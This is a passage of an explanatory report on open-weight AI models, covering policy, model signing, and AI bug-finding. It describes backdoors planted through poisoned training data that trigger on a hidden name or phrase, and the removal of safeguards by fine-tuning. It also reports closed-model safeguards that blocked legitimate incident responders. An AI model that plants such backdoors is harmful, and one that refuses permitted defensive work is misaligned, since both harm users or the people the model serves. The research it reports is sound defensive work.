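Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and OpenAI published the weights. The company was assessing its own product, although the researchers were frank about the study's limits. They did not give rival open models the same dangerous training, so they may have overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. They also used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, so a real attacker might have drawn more capability from the model.

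They also saw a weakness in relying on marginal risk alone. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look harmless while the series as a whole becomes dangerous. They therefore wanted developers to consider a model's absolute risk too. They warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

The other test, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), was whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford University, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removed documents on potentially dangerous biology from the training data of some. The strictest filter discarded about 8 percent of the documents in the main training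 set. Even a more elaborate filter, which passed suspicious documents to a second program for checking, used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about the removed topics, and about as well on unrelated questions. When the team then tried to teach them the missing material, the filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 rounds of training on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of text. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred rounds, often sooner.

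That is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues admit that a few thousand more rounds would cost an attacker little. They think good training material may be harder to get, since the harmless substitute they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. The team combined filtering with another safeguard that made this harder, but no defence they tried withstood extra training combined with supplied text. The models were small, and the tests measured knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. Filtering may also be much less useful against hacking, because hacking skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

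### How far open models trail

In July 2026, AISI published results on 70 narrow hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models had been six to ten months behind closed ones.

Other measurements show a somewhat larger gap. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. Kimi K3, whose release in July alarmed American companies, was still significantly below the newest closed models in preliminary tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

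If a closed model first shows a new hacking skill in January, then on these figures defenders can expect an open model to have it between about May and August. Anyone can then use it cheaply, without a company watching. AISI warned that the smaller gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, The Decoder reported. But the gap between releases measures only how much later an open model becomes available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes this gap from the time attackers need to switch to a new model and the time either side needs to put a new ability to use.

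A short gap also weakens the case for one company keeping its weights private. If a competitor will publish a similar model within months, withholding the weights only briefly delays the risks. That delay could be valuable if defenders use it to patch their systems, but critics who want more than a delay need rules that apply to every developer.

### What European law exempts

Kapoor and colleagues described open models as "partially exempt" from the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, and for the general-purpose models inside them. It mostly exempts open-source systems, but their providers must still follow the rules if a system has a high-risk use, such as hiring, has a use that the Act bans, or requires a disclosure, as chatbots and deepfakes do.

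The Act gives companies that provide general-purpose models four basic duties: to keep technical documents for regulators, give information to developers who build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act excuses open-source providers from the first two if they publish the weights and basic information about the model, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it. A model with downloadable weights can fail this test because of its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, for example, bans some uses and requires companies with over 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

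The exemption ends if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this when training has used more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Some of these duties make little sense for an open-weight model, since its weights are already public and the provider may never hear of an incident on someone else's computer.

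The Commission said in its 2025 guidelines that someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Few people who fine-tune models will use nearly that much. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, but it did not propose changing the open-source exemption for models.

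### California's dispute over modified models

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made the original developer responsible for much of what happened to a model later. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who did not.

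The duty extended to modified copies. Responsibility would have passed to someone who fine-tuned a model only if they spent over $10 million and used a large amount of computation on it. Otherwise, the original company would have remained responsible. Opponents, including Meta, argued that no company would publish weights if it might be held responsible for what strangers did with them. They said an engine maker should not be liable for every car that someone builds around its engine.

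Supporters of SB 1047 replied that it required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and that only the original developer could test a model before its release. They had also amended the bill so that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. The gpt-oss study suggests that testing for later modification is practical, at least for a rich company. OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, did this testing voluntarily a year later.

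Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He did not settle who should be responsible for a modified model. A year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not contain SB 1047's rules on modified copies.

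### The July 2026 letter

After the release of Kimi K3, the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), according to Fortune (2026). By 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter had 235 signatories. They included the Linux Foundation and Mozilla.

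The signatories concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to help researchers and new firms get computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also want the government to keep distillation (training one model on another's answers) generally legal and to address unlawful copying through narrower rules.

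In its supporting post three days later, the Linux Foundation concedes the same risks and adds that openness alone does not guarantee trust. It wants policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets and to distinguish transparent systems from opaque ones, rather than open from closed. It cites Hugging Face's use of an open model after a break-in. The post quotes Jim Zemlin, the foundation's chief executive, and the letter lists only organisations, so neither is evidence of what Behlendorf thinks.

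Many signatories stand to gain. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that Replit, a coding company that builds on other companies' models, benefits when models are cheaper. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit, but Amazon, Google, Intel and Microsoft, which had pledged money to OpenSSF in 2022, all signed too. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models, signed late. Anthropic did not sign, and the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

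Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. He said a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, because they are unlikely to be among the legitimate American businesses it would restrict. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. But he saw no reason to assume that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared it would help attackers more, because someone might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccinating a population takes years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thought they would be effective only if China took part.

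Anthropic has as much at stake as the signatories, but Amodei has a point about evidence. The fact that one open model helped Hugging Face's defenders does not show how much open models will help a bioterrorist. His proposal also allows for the possibility that the signatories are right, since an open model that passed the tests could be released.

On 4 August the White House showed companies a plan for voluntary testing before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report, cited people familiar with the plan as saying that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would be tested, though officials might add open ones after a breakthrough. Concern about irreversibility would suggest the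 reverse, since a company can still withdraw a closed model if a problem turns up later. Chinese open models also remained available, with no blanket ban as of mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) described a narrower response that included bans on government purchases and support for American competitors.

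## Whether open-source security methods work for AI

Many supporters of open models expect the methods that protect open-source software to protect AI too. How far they are right depends on what needs protecting. Existing methods work well for checking that a downloaded model file is genuine, but they reveal little about whether the model will behave safely. Maintainers of ordinary open-source code may want AI's help in finding and fixing flaws. AI has become very good at finding them, and maintainers now receive reports faster than they can deal with them.

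### Signing a model

OpenSSF points out that the people who train a model are often not the people who use it. A hospital might download a model from a public hosting site, and an attacker who broke into the site could replace the model with an altered copy. To guard against this, OpenSSF's AI working group extended sigstore, the free signing service for software, to AI models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full version in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The project's leaders came from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

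A model usually arrives as a folder containing the weights, the settings and other files. Signing and checking it works like this:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash.
2. The software writes a list of all the files and their hashes.
3. The developer proves their identity, receives a short-lived key and signs the list, so that one signature covers the whole folder.
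4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, and the developer publishes it in a separate file next to the model.
5. The user's software checks that the signature matches the key, that a certificate ties the key to the expected signer, and that the log contains the entry.
6. The software hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the list. The check fails if anyone has added, removed or changed a file.

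A developer can also sign with an ordinary long-term key. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the user then checks the signature against a public key they already trust.

Either way, the user has to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign an altered model under their own name and the signature will be valid. IBM therefore tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular company email address.

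Signing works as well on the billions of unreadable numbers in an AI model as on source code, because nobody has to understand a file to hash it.

### Poisoned training data

Suppose an attacker plants examples on the internet that train a model to give out private details whenever a message contains a certain phrase. A company fine-tunes a customer-service model on data that includes those examples, doesn't notice them, and signs the finished model. A customer who downloads it will find that the signature is valid, the signer is the right company and every hash matches, but the model will still leak private details when someone uses the phrase.

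Signatures on ordinary software have the same limit, as the XZ Utils back door showed, but programmers can at least search its source code. For a model, the company could inspect the training data instead, although that may not be enough either.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data can appear harmless until someone mixes it with clean data. In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, which contained no German. Another copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists to the 5,000, the resulting model answered in German 72 percent of the time if the user's message mentioned a particular name, and never otherwise.

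Clarke and colleagues saw a smaller effect that was more worrying in one way. Training on poisoned examples alone left a model's rate of misaligned answers at about 7 percent, the same as before training. With clean examples added, the rate rose to about 16 percent, but only under one instruction. They think clean examples give the model something to compare the poisoned ones with, so it learns to connect the unwanted behaviour with whatever sets the poisoned examples apart.

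A reviewer who tested each dataset separately could therefore approve both and still end up with a dangerous model. Testing the finished model might not reveal the danger, because the tester would have to try the right name or instruction. The experiments used small language models, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in the largest ones, but Clarke and colleagues also found it in a simple program that recognises handwritten digits.

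The result also limits how useful an inventory of training data, AI's counterpart to an SBOM, could be. It would help users trace a dataset that someone has already identified as bad, but it would be much less useful for finding one that does harm only in combination with others. Outsiders could study the combination if the developer released all the data, as Ai2 did with Olmo, though they might have to train models themselves to see its effects.

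### The Hugging Face break-in

Datasets can also carry ordinary malicious code, and older security methods do apply to that. In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face with a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processed it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents then ran code on the company's machines, collected passwords and keys, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models. Users who download signed models can check for alterations themselves.

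The company's staff used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the attackers had done. They first tried leading closed models through the developers' commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company said these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Staff therefore could not use the closed models for this work, though the models may well have been capable of it.

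The staff switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model themselves also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

This case is good evidence that safeguards can lock out a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that an open model was capable enough to analyse the log. A single case with no comparison is poor evidence on whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The case also doesn't show whether limits on open weights would have stopped the attack, because Hugging Face did not know when it published its account whether the agents ran on a closed or open-weight model.

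Closed-model companies could also remove part of the problem by loosening safeguards for vetted defenders. OpenAI already had a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) lists among the new security schemes of 2026. Defenders in such a programme would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

Hugging Face concluded from the incident that defenders should choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It added that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

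### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance later that month. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* presents the break-in as proof that defenders need open models as capable as the leading closed ones. It also credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the intrusion, whereas Hugging Face's account mentions the model only in connection with the analysis.

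The alliance began with more than 35 partners. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. By 4 August the alliance had over 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. In September the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the alliance had joined the foundation.

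So far the alliance has mostly delivered tools that its members built separately. NVIDIA released a framework that makes AI agents easier to test and trace. Mistral published the weights of a model that screens for unsafe content. Uber open-sourced parts of a system that reconstructs what an agent did and why. It was already using that system on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. The companies would probably have released some of these tools without an alliance.

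Most of these tools are ordinary code that people can read and repair. They can restrict what an agent can access, or record its actions, without anyone having to understand the model's weights. Open-source methods can therefore make AI products safer even if they cannot make the model itself safe. But the tools work only if people choose to install them, so they do not stop someone who downloads a model to misuse it.

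The members' main joint product is a draft called SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange). Under the proposal, organisations would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence. The people running the exchange would warn anyone affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. In early September SAFE was still out for comment, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed no other proposals.

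### AI that finds and repairs flaws

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the best early test of whether AI can defend ordinary code. In its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. OpenSSF and Microsoft advised the organisers and contestants.

For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code based on real projects. The seven teams' systems together found 54 of the flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 percent and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the final, they also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and wrote patches for 11. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and the teams spent about $152 per task.

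Behlendorf had told Congress that an outside review of a project costs $150,000 to $250,000. The contest figure isn't directly comparable, because a human review covers a whole project and the contest figure leaves out the time a maintainer would need to check a patch. But the gap is so large that finding flaws has clearly become much cheaper.

Four of the teams published their systems as open source on the day DARPA announced the results, and the agency said the other three would follow within weeks. It also offered another $1.4 million in prizes for getting the technology into software used by critical infrastructure. Publishing the tools doesn't show that maintainers adopted them. General-purpose models also soon became very capable at the same work. Language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in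 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

### More reports than repairs

Maintainers at first found AI bug-hunting a nuisance. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its cash rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because so many of the reports were AI-written rubbish. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, told Poireault that the quality improved sharply that spring, when Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Since then, the problem has been the number of reports. The OpenSSL team, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to roughly 70. In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the project's private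 security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different people were using the same tools and reporting the same flaws.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source code. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has reviewed it several times. In his November review, he counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 fixes. The dashboard counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while Garrity used the status shown in the ledger (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

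| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed (ledger) | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed (ledger) | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates (ledger) | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn (ledger) | 245 | 419 |
| Fixed by maintainers (dashboard) | 421 | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months. The dashboard gained 208, so repairs had not stalled. But the ledger's backlog of reported flaws grew by almost 2,800 over the same period, and even by the dashboard's count, maintainers had fixed only about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them.

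Some of that backlog may not deserve much attention. According to Anthropic (2026), outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 findings they checked, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers see no need to fix. Many other reports went to maintainers unchecked, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among flaws both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Of 34 Anthropic reports that curl had made public by November, the project had confirmed six as minor, had yet to assess nine, and had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, though someone still had to read those.

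OpenSSF advises making each report less work for the person receiving it. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) tells researchers to send a private demonstration of the flaw, a proposed patch and tests to stop the bug returning. It suggests that projects list the attacks they do and don't try to guard against, so that a maintainer can quickly reject a report about an attack that already requires full control of the machine. It also describes AI as a promising way to sort reports and spot duplicates. Maintainers would need access to the tools and time to learn them and act on the results, and the guide warns that many cannot afford the tools.

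### Paying for the repairs

AI now provides much of the scrutiny that Behlendorf thought open-source code lacked, and this changes which parts of his 2022 funding proposals look most useful. Much of the money for code reviews would have paid experts to find flaws. It would now make more sense to spend a larger share of it on people who can confirm reports, write patches and check that the patches break nothing. The plan also proposed a much cheaper incident-response team, which is closer to what maintainers now need.

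Companies have begun to organise help of this kind. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation started Akrites, an effort to repair flaws in critical open-source software, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic joined. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* warns that AI is finding flaws faster than maintainers can patch them. In September, companies also promised more money for package registries, the public libraries from which developers download components. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* that OpenSSF had called the existing funding inadequate because infrastructure and security costs were rising. The money keeps the registries running but does not pay maintainers to fix bugs.

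The backlog supports Behlendorf's view that help should go to the projects, where one fix can protect everyone who installs the update. It is weaker evidence that the projects mainly lack money. Maintainers were slow to accept Trellix's free, ready-made fixes. Anthropic can afford to hire help and uses six outside security firms to check its findings, but it still describes human review as the bottleneck.
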